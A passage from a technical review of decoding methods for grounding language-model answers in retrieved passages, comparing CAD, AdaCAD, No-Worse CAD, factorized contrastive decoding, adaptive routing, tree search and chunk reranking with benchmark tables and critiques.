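| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full CoDe | 35.2 | 29.9 | 90.8 |
| Equal weights for the two predictions | 34.9 | 32.1 | 89.2 |
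| No without-passage prediction | 34.7 | 27.3 | 90.8 |
| No similarity reward | 35.0 | 29.6 | 88.6 |
| No attention reward | 35.2 | 30.4 | 88.3 |
| No reranking | 35.6 | 33.9 | 85.5 |
| Greedy decoding | 31.4 | 30.0 | 86.9 |

With blending alone, CoDe was more creative and diverse than greedy decoding but less faithful, which is the usual trade-off. Reranking raised judged faithfulness by 5.3 points and lowered creativity by 4.0 points. That loss cancelled the creativity gained from blending, so the full method has the same creativity score as greedy decoding.

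The best evidence for blending comes from a version of CoDe that leaves out the prediction made without the passage and reranks only the one made with it. This version was as faithful as full CoDe but scored 2.6 points lower on creativity and slightly lower on coherence. So once the reranker is in place, blending makes replies more expressive with no measured loss of faithfulness.

Reranking alone, without blending, raised diversity from 31.4 to 34.7, which is most of CoDe's advantage. It is unclear why reranking has this effect, since CAD also favours the passage but has lower diversity than greedy decoding.

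The evidence for the adaptive weight is weaker. The paper describes equal weights as worse for both faithfulness and expressiveness, but creativity rose from 29.9 to 32.1 with equal weights. Equal weights mean w = 0.5, while CoDe's formula usually gives the passage much more weight. The adaptive version may be more faithful only because it relies more on the passage. The study doesn't compare it with a fixed weight of about 0.8, which would show whether adjusting the weight at each token helps.

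### Does CoDe break the trade-off?

Compared with greedy decoding, CoDe mostly does what its designers intended. These are the changes in points on FaithDial when each model switched from greedy decoding to CoDe:

| Model | Diversity | Coherence | Creativity | Judged faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | +4.2 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.7 | +2.0 | −0.6 | +2.4 |
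| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3 | +1.1 | −0.4 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.9 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | +1.2 | +0.4 | −2.6 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.8 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +0.7 |

Diversity and judged faithfulness rose together on all six models, which would not happen if there were a strict trade-off between them. Creativity didn't improve overall, and top-k sampling scored 1.3 to 8.9 points higher on it than CoDe on every model, so people who care most about rewording the passage would still have to choose between the two methods. However, the creativity score is a poor measure of how well a reply uses its passage, so CoDe's replies may not be less inventive.

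The gains were smallest on the largest model. FaithDial's test set has about 3,500 replies, and a difference of 0.7 points in judged faithfulness could easily be due to chance. Greedy decoding with Qwen2.5-14B was already 91.9 per cent faithful by this measure, which leaves less room for improvement. Whether CoDe would help much larger models is unknown.

Some choices in the study may also have favoured CoDe. The researchers tried several values of its two main settings on FaithDial, the dataset behind most of their results, but tested each competing method at only one setting. They ran CAD at α = 1, which is stronger than the 0.5 that Shi and colleagues used for summaries. A lower value would probably have made CAD copy less. They also left out DoGe, although it is their own earlier method and had the same aim. The scores in the two papers aren't comparable, because greedy decoding has a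 FaithCritic score of 36.5 in one and 28.5 in the other.

All the dialogue tests supplied a relevant passage that human annotators had chosen. CoDe's reranker rewards closeness to the passage whether or not the passage is true or relevant. Yang and colleagues warned in 2024 that DoGe is likely to spread misinformation if its source contains any, and the same applies to CoDe.

The paper's own examples suggest that the scores miss some faults. CoDe gave albums instead of songs in the Madonna dialogue and added an unsupported suggestion in the nursing-home one. The ideal reply in the paper's opening figure has a similar problem. It says that the basketball player Seth Curry has "played for several teams, including the Charlotte Hornets". The passage in the preprint mentions his move to the Hornets. Yang and colleagues' published version of March 2026 omits that sentence from the passage, but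 the reply still mentions the Hornets, which makes it unfaithful by the paper's own definition.

### The cost of each token

CoDe needs no additional training or extra models, but it does need more computation for every token, although Yang and colleagues describe it as needing no additional "training, model, or generation budgets". The paper reports no timings, so readers have to infer the extra computation from the steps of the method.

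Greedy decoding runs the model once per token. FECS needs an internal vector for each of its four candidates, so it runs the model on all four. The run for the winning candidate also yields the prediction for the next token, which makes four runs per token in total. CoDe needs the same four runs with the passage, plus one run without it:

| Method | Runs per token | Runs for a 60-token reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
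| Greedy | 1 | 60 |
| CAD | 2 | 120 |
| FECS | 4 | 240 |
| CoDe | 5 | 300 |

This assumes a straightforward implementation that stores earlier computations. CAD and CoDe must also process the conversation twice at the start, once with the passage and once without it.

Five runs take less than five times as long as one, because a graphics processor can handle several candidates at once. But CoDe has to finish the prediction without the passage before it can select the four tokens to rerank. It could avoid this wait by also running all four candidates without the passage, which would raise the total to eight runs per token.

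The closest timings come from Yang and colleagues' 2024 tests on FaithDial. Greedy decoding took 1.02 seconds per reply, beam search 1.58, DoGe 1.61 and FECS 2.15. DoGe is faster than FECS because it reranks only some of the tokens. CoDe reranks all of them and also makes the prediction without the passage, so it would probably be somewhat slower than FECS and take more than twice as long as greedy decoding.

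The relative slowdown also depends on the length of the text. In the largest models Chen and colleagues tested, FECS took 1.4 times as long as greedy decoding for dialogue (5.28 against 3.84 seconds) but 3.4 times as long for news summaries (8.16 against 2.42 seconds), where the source is a whole article.

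## Deciding how far to trust the passage

CAD and CoDe apply the same formula to every passage, but how far a model should trust a passage depends on what the passage contains and what the model already knows. Suppose a user asks when *True Blue* came out:

| Situation | Model's memory | Passage | Best answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | 1985 | 1986 | 1986 |
| Agreement | 1986 | 1986 | 1986 |
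| Resistance | 1986 | 1990 | Disputed |
| Missing answer | 1986 or nothing | No date | Disputed |

A decoding method has no such labels, only the model's predictions with and without the passage. These differ both when the passage corrects a mistake and when it introduces one, so it's impossible to tell from the size of the difference which has happened.

Researchers usually test correction with NQ-Swap. Its passages are false, but each swapped fact stands in for an update that the model hasn't learned.

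### How CAD breaks answers that were right

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, built a counterpart to NQ-Swap for agreement. They had Llama-3-70B answer 500 questions, then edited the passages so that they gave the model's own answers. Every passage in this set, NQ-Synth, therefore agrees with the model, whether or not the answer is true. The table shows the same model's accuracy in per cent:

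| Method | NQ-Swap (conflict) | NQ-Synth (agreement) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 51.6 | 88.2 |
| CAD | 79.6 | 64.0 |
| AdaCAD | 62.8 | 86.4 |

CAD lowers the model's score by 24 points on questions where its memory and the passage give the same answer. By these figures, CAD beats greedy decoding only if more than about 46 per cent of passages contradict the model. AdaCAD, the method Wang's team proposes, beats greedy decoding if more than about 14 per cent do.

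CAD leaves a prediction unchanged if the passage has no effect on it, but predictions made with and without the passage can agree on the answer and still assign different probabilities to tokens. Wang and colleagues compared the order of the 20 most likely tokens before and after each adjustment. For CAD, the rank correlation was 0.56 on NQ-Swap, where the passage conflicts with what the model learned in training, and 0.57 on NQ-Synth, where it does not. CAD therefore reorders the leading tokens about as much without a conflict as with one.

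In an example from *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026), a user asks who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The correct answer, Michael Gambon, is already part of the model's knowledge and also appears in the passage. Greedy decoding gives this answer, but CAD gives "Richard Harris", the first actor. The model probably rated Gambon's name as likely even without the passage, so CAD gave it little or no boost.

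CAD can severely reduce accuracy on ordinary passages. TriviaQA's passages normally support the true answer, which models often know. Zhou and colleagues found that CAD lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy on TriviaQA from 88.6 to 55.8 per cent. On SQuAD, another set of questions with ordinary passages, it lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 67.5 to 25.2 per cent.

### Matching the strength to the disagreement

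AdaCAD uses CAD's formula but recalculates the strength α for every token. It sets α to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predictions with and without the passage, so α ranges from 0 (ordinary decoding) to 1 (the usual CAD setting for question answering).

This protects natural wording. In the earlier World Cup example, CAD at α = 1 replaced "They" with "Argentina". The divergence is only about 0.12, so AdaCAD raises the score of "Argentina" from 0.30 to 0.37 and keeps "They", which scores 0.60.

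The same caution can leave an error uncorrected. In the example where the model's memory contains only two Argentine wins, correcting the answer takes an α of at least 0.12, but AdaCAD sets α to the divergence, which is 0.095. As a result, "two" still has a probability of 46 per cent, against 44 per cent for "three".

The full results show a similar trade-off. On NQ-Swap, Llama3-8B scored 47.8 per cent with greedy decoding, 62.3 with AdaCAD and 77.9 with CAD. On the five other question-answering sets, it averaged 62.9 with greedy decoding, 62.6 with AdaCAD and 59.2 with CAD, even though Wang and colleagues tuned CAD's α separately for each set. AdaCAD avoids most of CAD's loss in accuracy on those five sets, but its overall gain over greedy decoding with this model comes entirely from NQ-Swap, where facts in the passages have been swapped.

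Divergence is also an imperfect sign of conflict. AdaCAD's highest α in each answer averaged 0.45 on NQ-Swap and 0.28 on NQ-Synth, where there was no conflict. In summaries, the predictions barely differ at first, perhaps because models often open with generic phrases, so Wang's team set a minimum α of 0.3 for summaries. With this minimum, Llama3-70B's summaries of meetings scored 85.1 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of consistency with the source, compared with 83.9 for CAD and 76.7 for greedy decoding.

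Other methods use different signs of conflict. COIECD checks each candidate token against an entropy limit and, at its usual setting, applies CAD only to tokens that break it. CoCoA sets the passage's weight from the divergence, the change in entropy and the lead of the top token. However, Jiang and colleagues found that CoCoA's public code fixes the weight by default, which makes it equivalent to CAD at α = 0.5.

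Zhou and colleagues instead predict whether there is a conflict before choosing how to decode. A small classifier makes the prediction from how the model divides its attention between the passage and its own output. If it predicts no conflict, the model uses greedy decoding. Otherwise, the model uses a form of CAD with varying strength. With this method, Llama3-8B scored 88.0 per cent on TriviaQA, almost the same as with greedy decoding, and 65.3 per cent on NQ-Swap, compared with 56.0 per cent for CAD.

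However, the paper describes the attention score inconsistently. It treats a high score as a sign that the model relies on the passage, but the published formula gives the share of attention on the model's own output. The classifier could learn to use the score under either definition, but the rule that varies the strength of the contrast could not adapt. Under the published formula, that rule would weaken the contrast when the model paid less attention to the passage.

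### Copying the prediction from memory

Even a weak contrast can change a correct answer. No-Worse CAD therefore leaves some predictions exactly as they were without the passage. For each token, it works as follows:

1. If the divergence is at most 0.3 and the top token without the passage leads the next by at least 0.30, it copies the without-passage prediction.
2. Otherwise, if the top token with the passage leads by at least 0.05, it uses the with-passage prediction.
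3. Otherwise, it uses a contrastive method, by default CoCoA.

Step 3 handles only 1 to 2 per cent of tokens, and removing it hardly changed the scores in a small test. The method therefore almost always chooses between the two ordinary predictions.

Tao and Agrawal prove that, whenever step 1 applies, greedy decoding picks the same token as it would without the passage. This follows directly from copying the prediction. The guarantee is weaker than the method's name suggests, because if step 1 fails to apply at a single token, the rest of the answer can change.

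The rule also preserves wrong answers that the model has memorized. In the World Cup example, the divergence is 0.095 and "two" leads by 0.70 without the passage, so the method outputs "two". It would still output "two" if the passage had raised the probability of "three" to 0.55 and lowered that of "two" to 0.35, because the divergence would be only 0.19. In that case, greedy decoding with the passage would output "three", the correct answer.

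Tao and Agrawal measured this trade-off with three kinds of passage. Restated passages repeat an answer that the model already knows. Distractors accompany questions that the model can also answer, but offer tempting alternatives. For example, one question asks when the United States normalised relations with China. The answer is January 1, 1979, but the passage mentions a major announcement in 1978, and greedy decoding answers "1978". Helpful passages supply answers that the model gets wrong on its own but right with the passage. The table shows how often a version with only step 1's gate gave the correct answer, in per cent:

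| Divergence threshold | Restated | Distractor | Helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 94.6 | 78.6 | 90.2 |
| 0.3 | 96.8 | 87.6 | 83.3 |
| 0.5 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 45.5 |

Raising the threshold protects more correct memories but blocks more corrections. The researchers chose 0.3 using the same questions they report results on, so the scores are probably optimistic. The results for distractors are inconsistent. On a broader set that includes questions the model couldn't answer alone, Llama-3.1-8B scores 66.0 per cent in the main table but about 30 per cent in two other tables with the same thresholds.

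Some distractors are false, not just unhelpful. One implies that the Articles of Confederation took effect in 1780, when the correct date is March 1, 1781. A model therefore scores better on part of the test by rejecting its passage.

Lee and colleagues wrote their own version of No-Worse CAD and tested it on six models. It scored within 0.3 points of ordinary sampling on both counterfactual and ordinary passages, so it did no harm but helped very little. They used random sampling, which the guarantee for greedy decoding doesn't cover, and a threshold of 0.1, which had worked best in their development tests.

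### Contrasting the instruction and the passage separately

Lee and colleagues swapped in an unrelated passage, as described earlier. They also tested a prompt that keeps the original passage but tells the model to ignore it and use its own knowledge.

They then measured how far each change lowered the log-probability of the tokens that the model had originally written. The unit is the nat, and a drop of 1 nat divides a probability by about 2.7. These are medians over the six models, for 200 questions with swapped passages and the same questions with the original ones:

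| What changed | Swapped passages | Original passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | 0.37 nats | 0.15 nats |
| Passage | 7.2 nats | 5.0 nats |

The passage has a far larger effect than the instruction, but the instruction's effect depends more on whether the passage conflicts with the model's own knowledge. The instruction's effect falls by 59 per cent on the original passages, while the passage's effect falls by 31 per cent. This makes sense, because "use the passage" and "use your own knowledge" lead to the same answer when the passage and the model agree.

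Factorized contrastive decoding therefore boosts the effect of the instruction more strongly than that of the passage. It gives token y the score

ℓ(y) + 1.0 · [ℓ(y) − ℓ_D(y)] + 0.5 · [ℓ(y) − ℓ_E(y)],

where ℓ is the log-probability under the full prompt, ℓ_D under the opposite instruction and ℓ_E with the unrelated passage.

Suppose the model reads the altered album passage, which dates *True Blue* to 1990, and chooses only between 1990 and 1986. The probability of 1990 is 0.40 with the full prompt, 0.20 with the opposite instruction and 0.05 with the unrelated passage. The odds of 1990 against 1986 start at 0.67. The contrast with the opposite instruction multiplies them by 2.7, and the contrast with the unrelated passage multiplies them by 3.6. The odds become 6.3, which gives 1990 a probability of 86 per cent.

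Lee and colleagues tested the method on two sets of counterfactual passages and three of ordinary ones. These are average scores for the six models, which have 1.7 to 14 billion parameters:

| Method | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 67.5 |
| No-Worse CAD | 60.6 | 74.8 | 67.7 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 | 69.1 |
| Passage contrast only | 66.1 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
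| Instruction contrast only | 66.0 | 74.7 | 70.4 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 70.3 |
| COIECD | 68.0 | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| Factorized | 67.4 | 75.5 | 71.5 |

Factorized decoding gained almost as much as CAD on counterfactual passages without CAD's loss on ordinary ones. CAD gave wrong answers to 7.1 per cent of the questions that sampling answered correctly on ordinary passages, compared with 3.7 per cent for factorized decoding. When asked who plays Zooey in *I Love You, Man*, for instance, CAD gave the character's full name, Zooey Rice, while factorized decoding correctly gave Rashida Jones.

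The improvement on ordinary passages comes mainly from Mistral-7B. It gained 7.0 points, partly because its answers became shorter, which raises the score. The other five models lost 0.4 points on average, much less than the 2.6 points they lost with CAD. On the larger Qwen3-32B, factorized decoding raised the score for counterfactual passages from 62.2 to 70.3 but lowered it for ordinary passages from 82.3 to 80.1.

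So the method improves on CAD's trade-off but doesn't remove it. It also takes 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling, because the model processes three prompts for every token.

### When the passage is wrong

These tests treat a passage that contradicts the model as correct, except for some of Tao and Agrawal's distractors. Jiang and colleagues also wanted to test whether a model could keep a correct answer when given a false passage. Their benchmark, TriState-Bench, has separate tests for correction, resistance and agreement.

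The researchers collected 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms, wrote three versions of a question about each, and asked each model all three without a passage. If the model got every version right, they paired the fact with a true passage to test whether the model would agree with it, and a false one to test whether the model would resist it. If the model got every version wrong, they used a true passage to test whether it would correct its answer. They discarded facts that a model answered inconsistently, and sampled 400 questions per test.

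This sorting matters because one model may have learned a fact that another has not. The four main models consistently got between 11 and 20 per cent of the facts wrong.

Jiang and colleagues also propose a method, adaptive regime routing, which can move the prediction towards the passage or back towards memory. It has two parts:

- **The gate** compares the highest probability in each prediction. If it is higher with the passage, the method pushes further towards the passage. Otherwise it pulls back towards memory.
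- **The strength**, s, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so larger disagreements produce larger adjustments.

The method sets τ, the number that controls how the predictions combine, to 1 + s when it trusts the passage and to 1 − s when it doesn't. So τ can range from 0 (memory alone) to 2 (CAD at α = 1).

These are the percentages of exact matches, first with greedy decoding, then with routing. The last column shows how many of the resistance questions the models answered correctly without a passage.

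| Model | Correction | Resistance | Agreement | Resistance, no passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | 59.5 → 75.0 | 4.5 → 33.3 | 64.8 → 76.8 | 91.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3 → 88.0 | 5.3 → 22.5 | 82.8 → 82.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 → 85.8 | 1.0 → 15.8 | 86.0 → 88.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama2-13B | 86.5 → 84.3 | 1.8 → 17.0 | 93.8 → 93.8 | 94.3 |

A single false passage eliminated nearly all the correct answers under greedy decoding. Routing recovered between a sixth and a third of them. CAD, AdaCAD, COIECD and CoCoA resisted false passages no better than greedy decoding did, as one would expect of methods that push the model towards the passage.

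The paper's claim that this gain comes without a loss on correction or agreement is slightly too generous. Correction fell by 2 to 4 points on three of the four models. Among instruction-tuned versions, Llama2-13B's correction fell much further, from 77.0 to 59.2 per cent. Routing also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on Natural Questions with ordinary passages from 60.4 to 48.4 per cent.

Still, routing works better than a fixed blend for every question. At τ = 0.5, halfway between memory and the passage, Llama3-8B scored 42.5 per cent on resistance and 40.8 per cent on correction. Routing scored lower on resistance but almost twice as high on correction.

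Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain on resistance to the direction of the adjustment rather than its exact strength. But the strength formula accounts for most of Qwen2.5-7B's overall gain across the three tests. The model averaged 58.8 per cent with greedy decoding, 59.9 with a constant strength of 0.5, and 63.3 with the full method.

### Why confidence might show which side is right

The gate relies on how models usually behave when they haven't learned a fact. They tend to spread probability over several answers, and a clear passage then concentrates it on one, so rising confidence is a sign that the passage is correcting the model. A model that has learned a fact well starts out confident, and a passage that contradicts the fact may split the probability between two answers. Falling confidence then suggests that the passage is wrong.

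Checking only whether the top token changes doesn't distinguish correction from resistance, because the token changes in both cases. Jiang and colleagues found that this check did little better than chance, while the gate did clearly better.

Suppose a passage wrongly names Lyon as the capital of France. The figures below are invented, and "anything else" stands for a single token.

| Next token | No passage | Hesitant, with passage | Confident, with passage |
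| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Lyon | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| anything else | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In the hesitant case, greedy decoding produces "Lyon". But the highest probability has fallen from 0.95 to 0.60, so the gate favours memory. The divergence is 0.35, which gives τ = 0.65 and raises the probability of "Paris" to 69 per cent.

In the confident case, the highest probability rises from 0.95 to 0.97, so the gate favours the passage. The divergence is 0.87, and the method raises the probability of Lyon above 99 per cent. The method therefore supports a false passage most strongly when it is convincing, because the confidence and the divergence are both high.

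The false passages in TriState-Bench may be easier to reject than real misinformation. One presents John Adams as the first president of the United States, serving from 1789 to 1797. Those dates are Washington's, so a model has an extra clue that something is wrong. A false passage with consistent details would probably leave the model more confident.

The gate can also reject a true passage. In the World Cup example, the highest probability falls from 0.80 to 0.50 because the passage conflicts with the model's outdated memory. Routing then moves the prediction back towards "two". DoGe's confidence rule fails here for the same reason.

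Confidence measures how certain the model is of the next token. With a passage in the prompt, this depends largely on how clearly the passage states its answer, and a false statement can be as clear as a true one. The benchmark also excludes facts on which models give inconsistent answers, where their memory is likely to be less reliable.

### Whether a model should repeat a false passage

Researchers disagree about what a good answer is when the passage is wrong. Lee and colleagues hold that an answer should come from the passage even if it contradicts what the model learned. A passage may report recent events or contain information that only the user has, and the model often can't tell such information from an error. A reader can also check an answer against the passage, but can't inspect the model's memory. Lee and colleagues accept that their method will make models repeat false statements,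 so they advise anyone who retrieves text from uncontrolled sources to check it before the model answers.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a trustworthy passage is only a special case. Search results can be wrong or irrelevant, and a method that always amplifies their influence will replace correct answers with false ones. Yang and colleagues similarly argued in 2024 that models should be free to use correct knowledge that the passage lacks.

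Both approaches can cause errors. A model that always follows its passage will repeat the passage's mistakes, such as naming Lyon as the capital of France. If the model instead weighs the passage against what it learned in training, it may silently replace a figure in a company's latest report with one from last year.

Benchmarks differ on whether a model should follow the passage or its own memory when the two conflict. NQ-Swap and the resistance test in TriState-Bench both replace a true answer with a false one of the same type, but an answer from memory is marked wrong on NQ-Swap and right on the resistance test. A method can't do well on both unless it finds some difference between their passages other than whether they are true.

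The prompt's wording makes the resistance test harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues tell the model to answer "using only the references listed below", so a model that answers "Paris" instead of "Lyon" violates its instructions. The test measures whether a model still gives the true answer, but not whether that is the right response to the prompt.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the question is about the document or the world. Someone who asks what date a contract gives wants that date even if it is a misprint, but someone who asks for the capital of France probably wants Paris, whatever the passage says. Developers can say in the prompt which they want. The resistance test would be fairer if it asked models to correct clear errors.

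A careful person might answer that the passage names Lyon as France's capital but that the capital is actually Paris. This would tell the reader about the conflict and satisfy most people, whether they favor the passage or outside knowledge. However, exact-match scoring gives it no credit, and methods that shift probability between two competing tokens aren't designed to produce it.

### When the passage lacks the answer

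If the passage doesn't contain the answer, pushing the model to rely on it may only make the model pick a wrong detail from the text. The model can instead answer from memory, as No-Worse CAD encourages, or say that the passage doesn't contain the answer. The second option is safer if the user wants every claim to have a source.

FaithEval, which Yifei Ming and colleagues published in 2025, tests this directly. One part has passages that lack the answer, another has passages that contradict each other, and a third pairs multiple-choice questions with passages that support a false option. Lee and colleagues used the first part and told models to reply "unknown" when the answer was missing.

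Under ordinary sampling, the six models correctly declined to answer 44.1 per cent of the time. Factorized decoding raised this to 50.0 per cent without additional tuning. Llama-3.1-8B improved most, from 43.1 to 54.8 per cent, and Mistral-7B least, from 40.1 to 43.0 per cent. Even with an explicit instruction and a method that strengthens it, the models gave an unsupported answer about half the time.

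The improvement probably comes from the contrast with the opposite instruction. That version of the prompt also drops the request to reply "unknown", so the method boosts "unknown" when the request has made it more likely. But the test contains only unanswerable questions, so a model that always replied "unknown" would score 100 per cent. The test doesn't show whether the method also makes models decline questions that the passage does answer, as CAD did when it replied "not provided" to the question about the US hockey team.

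*When to Speak, When to Abstain* (2024) brings abstention into the decoding itself. In addition to a prompt for answering from memory and one for answering from the passage, it uses a third that asks the model to abstain. One of the simpler rules that the paper tests as a baseline, called ACD-A, sets weights from the entropy of the three predictions. The weight of the passage is

w_passage = 1 − H_passage / (H_memory + H_passage + H_abstain),

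and the weight of abstention has the same form, with H_abstain on top. If the entropies are 2 bits for memory, 1.5 for the passage and 0.5 for abstention, the passage gets a weight of 0.63 and abstention gets 0.88. Another baseline compares the entropy of the three predictions only at the first token, then writes the whole answer with the most certain prompt.

Both rules assume that the most certain prediction is the most reliable. A misleading passage can make the model certain of a wrong prediction, as in the Lyon example. An abstention prompt might also make the model certain because it leads to a stock phrase, whether or not the passage contains the answer.

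Abstaining can also withhold correct answers, which tests of unanswerable questions can't measure. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models assess their own knowledge before answering multiple-choice questions without a passage. This reduced wrong answers from 13.1 to 8.9 per cent of all questions. But on average, the models would otherwise have correctly answered 69 per cent of the questions they declined.

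## Checking and reranking spans and whole answers

Methods that adjust single tokens have to act before there is a claim to check. Suppose a reply has got as far as "*True Blue* came out in". No passage can support or contradict this until the next token makes it a claim.

In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared scoring unfinished summaries with scoring complete ones. As the summarisation model BART summarised BBC articles from XSum, they added a faithfulness score to each candidate token. With greedy decoding alone, the error detector DAE flagged 65.4 per cent of the summaries. Scoring the unfinished summary at each step lowered this only to 64.1 per cent. Completing the summary for each candidate and scoring the whole text lowered it to 60.5 per cent.

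A method can therefore either predict how an unfinished text will turn out or wait until a longer piece is complete.

### Searching ahead one token at a time

Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023) take the first approach in *KCTS*. Their method, knowledge-constrained tree search, uses a classifier that estimates whether the passage supports a reply. To make the classifier work on unfinished replies, they train it with a label for every token, which is 1 before the first unsupported token and 0 from that token on. Some earlier methods gave every token the label of the whole reply, so a harmless opening counted as a hallucination if an error came later.

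People had not labelled replies this way, so the researchers made their own examples. They paired some replies with the wrong passage and labelled every token 0. They cut others off at a random point, let a model continue them at a high temperature, and labelled only the continuation 0. These labels are rough because the passage probably supported some of the continuations, as an automatic groundedness score fell only from 0.95 to 0.63 for the continued dialogue replies.

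To choose each token, the program repeats four steps 50 times:

1. It follows the most promising branch of possible continuations to its end.
2. It adds the model's 50 most likely next tokens as new branches.
3. The classifier scores the text at the point the search has reached.
4. The program averages this score into every token along the branch.

It then writes the first token that the search visited most often. A branch is promising if it has a high value of

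average score + 3p · √N/(1 + n),

where p is the token's probability, n is the number of visits to it and N is the number of visits to the token before it. Suppose N is 16 and the passage dates *True Blue* to 1986. The token "1985" has a probability of 0.6, ten visits and an average score of 0.3, which gives 0.95. The token "1986" has a probability of 0.3, five visits and an average score of 0.9, which gives 1.50, so the search explores "1986" next.

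Choi and colleagues tested the method on Wizard of Wikipedia with Flan-T5 XL, a model with 3 billion parameters. The groundedness and naturalness scores come from UniEval, an automatic evaluator. The copying metric measures how closely the reply's wording matches the passage.

| Method | Groundedness | Naturalness | Copying | Guiding classifier's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | 75.7 | 71.7 | 37.1 | 88.8 |
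| Reranking, older classifier | 83.5 | 73.7 | 54.0 | 94.5 |
| Tree search, older classifier | 83.9 | 74.5 | 54.2 | 95.1 |
| Reranking, new classifier | 87.9 | 70.3 | 56.6 | 97.5 |
| KCTS (tree search, new classifier) | 91.8 | 62.3 | 51.9 | 98.3 |
| Fine-tuned model, no search | 95.2 | 76.4 | 37.8 | 97.9 |

Searching ahead raised groundedness by 3.9 points with the new classifier but only 0.4 with the older one, so it seems to help only if the classifier is accurate on unfinished text. On news summaries, it barely raised groundedness even with the new classifier.

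KCTS also made replies less natural by UniEval's measure and increased copying, but human ratings were more favourable. Three evaluators, including two of the paper's authors, rated 100 replies on a three-point scale. Compared with the base model, KCTS raised groundedness from 1.95 to 2.37 and fluency from 2.64 to 2.92. The evaluators marked 17 per cent of its replies as unnatural copies, up from 12 per cent. Without the copies, groundedness still rose from 1.81 to 2.24, so copying explains little of the gain.

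The search takes 50 runs of the language model and 50 of the classifier for each token, so a 32-token reply needs 3,200 runs, compared with 32 for greedy decoding. Using the search only for the first few tokens and sampling the rest reduces the computation. Searching for the first five tokens raised groundedness to 85.9, which is about 63 per cent of the full gain with less than a sixth of the searching.

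Later methods use computation more selectively. *Monitoring Decoding* (2025) checks the text every few tokens and searches for replacements only where it finds a likely hallucination. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) guides its tree search with an entailment model and can retrieve more documents partway through an answer. KCTS cannot do this, and its tests supplied the right passage from the start.

### Choosing among chunks and sentences

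Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, score chunks of eight tokens by where the model's attention went while it wrote them. Their score can't choose between single tokens, because the model computes its attention before it picks a token, so every candidate has the same attention pattern. (CoDe gets round this by running the model on each candidate.)

For each attention head, the lookback ratio compares the average attention per prompt token with the average per token of the answer so far. If 200 prompt tokens receive 60 per cent of a head's attention and 20 answer tokens receive the other 40 per cent, the averages are 0.003 and 0.02, and the ratio is 0.003/(0.003 + 0.02), or 0.13. Llama-2-7B-chat has 1,024 heads, each with its own ratio. The program averages each head's ratio over a chunk of the answer, and a simple classifier uses these averages to estimate the probability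 that the chunk is faithful.

More attention to the passage predicts faithful text for some heads, while for others more attention to the answer so far does. Detection got worse when Chuang and colleagues gave the classifier only one kind of head. They suggest that the second kind keeps the answer consistent with itself.

To write an answer, the model samples eight possible chunks, the program keeps the one with the highest score, and the process repeats. These are the percentages of correct answers when different scorers choose among the chunks:

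| Method | XSum summaries | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding, no chunks | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| Classifier on the model's internal vectors | 47.5–48.9 | 73.0–73.9 |
| Large entailment model | 59.0 | 74.2 |
| Lookback Lens | 58.6 | 74.2 |

The choice of scorer clearly matters on XSum. On Natural Questions, every scorer beat greedy decoding, so attention may account for little of the 3-point gain. GPT-4o both labelled the roughly 1,000 training summaries for Lookback Lens and judged the XSum results, which could have favoured Lookback Lens. However, the entailment model did just as well after training on about 731,000 other examples, and people agreed with 97 per cent of GPT-4o's judgments in a small check.

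The model writes eight chunks for every one it keeps. The method can't correct an error if all eight chunks contain one. If each chunk has a 20 per cent chance of being right, at least one of the eight is right 83 per cent of the time, but if each has a 2 per cent chance, this drops to 15 per cent. When the model assigns a high probability to a false claim, the scorer will therefore rarely have a good alternative to choose.

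Other researchers disagree about how good the detector is. *AggTruth* (2025) describes it as the best available for checking text in short windows as it is written. In *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), the detector had the lowest F1 of the methods tested and labelled almost everything as faithful. With eight-token windows, its F1 was 20.5 per cent on one task and below 1 per cent on the other two. This serious fault in a detector matters less in a reranker, which only has to score the best chunk above the others.

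*COMPASS* (2025) adjusts the attention heads as the model writes, so it doesn't need to sample several chunks, and it reports fewer hallucinations than Lookback Lens. Other successors still sample but change the score or the unit of text they score. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026), aimed at reasoning tasks, uses a contrastive score to rank chunks and choose which partial answers to continue, instead of using the contrast to change each token.

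A whole sentence is a more natural unit, since it usually completes at least one claim. *Think More, Hallucinate Less* (2025) runs a tree search in which every step is a sentence. *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve* (2025) trains a model to score the faithfulness of its own sentences. The model keeps several partial answers, samples several next sentences for each and continues with the best. It then returns the answer with the highest faithfulness score, adjusted for length. A model that grades itself needs no separate checker, but it may fail to catch the errors it made while writing.

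### Ranking complete summaries

Once a summary is finished, an ordinary faithfulness measure can check all of it. Wan and colleagues used BART with beam search to generate ten candidate summaries, then picked the one with the highest weighted combination of four automatic scores. They chose the weights to match human judgments of faithfulness.

Their other method, lookahead, checks whole summaries during generation. For each of the five most likely next tokens, the model completes the summary greedily. The program scores each completed summary for faithfulness and adds the weighted score to the token's log-probability. It keeps only the chosen token, so it discards most of the text it generates.

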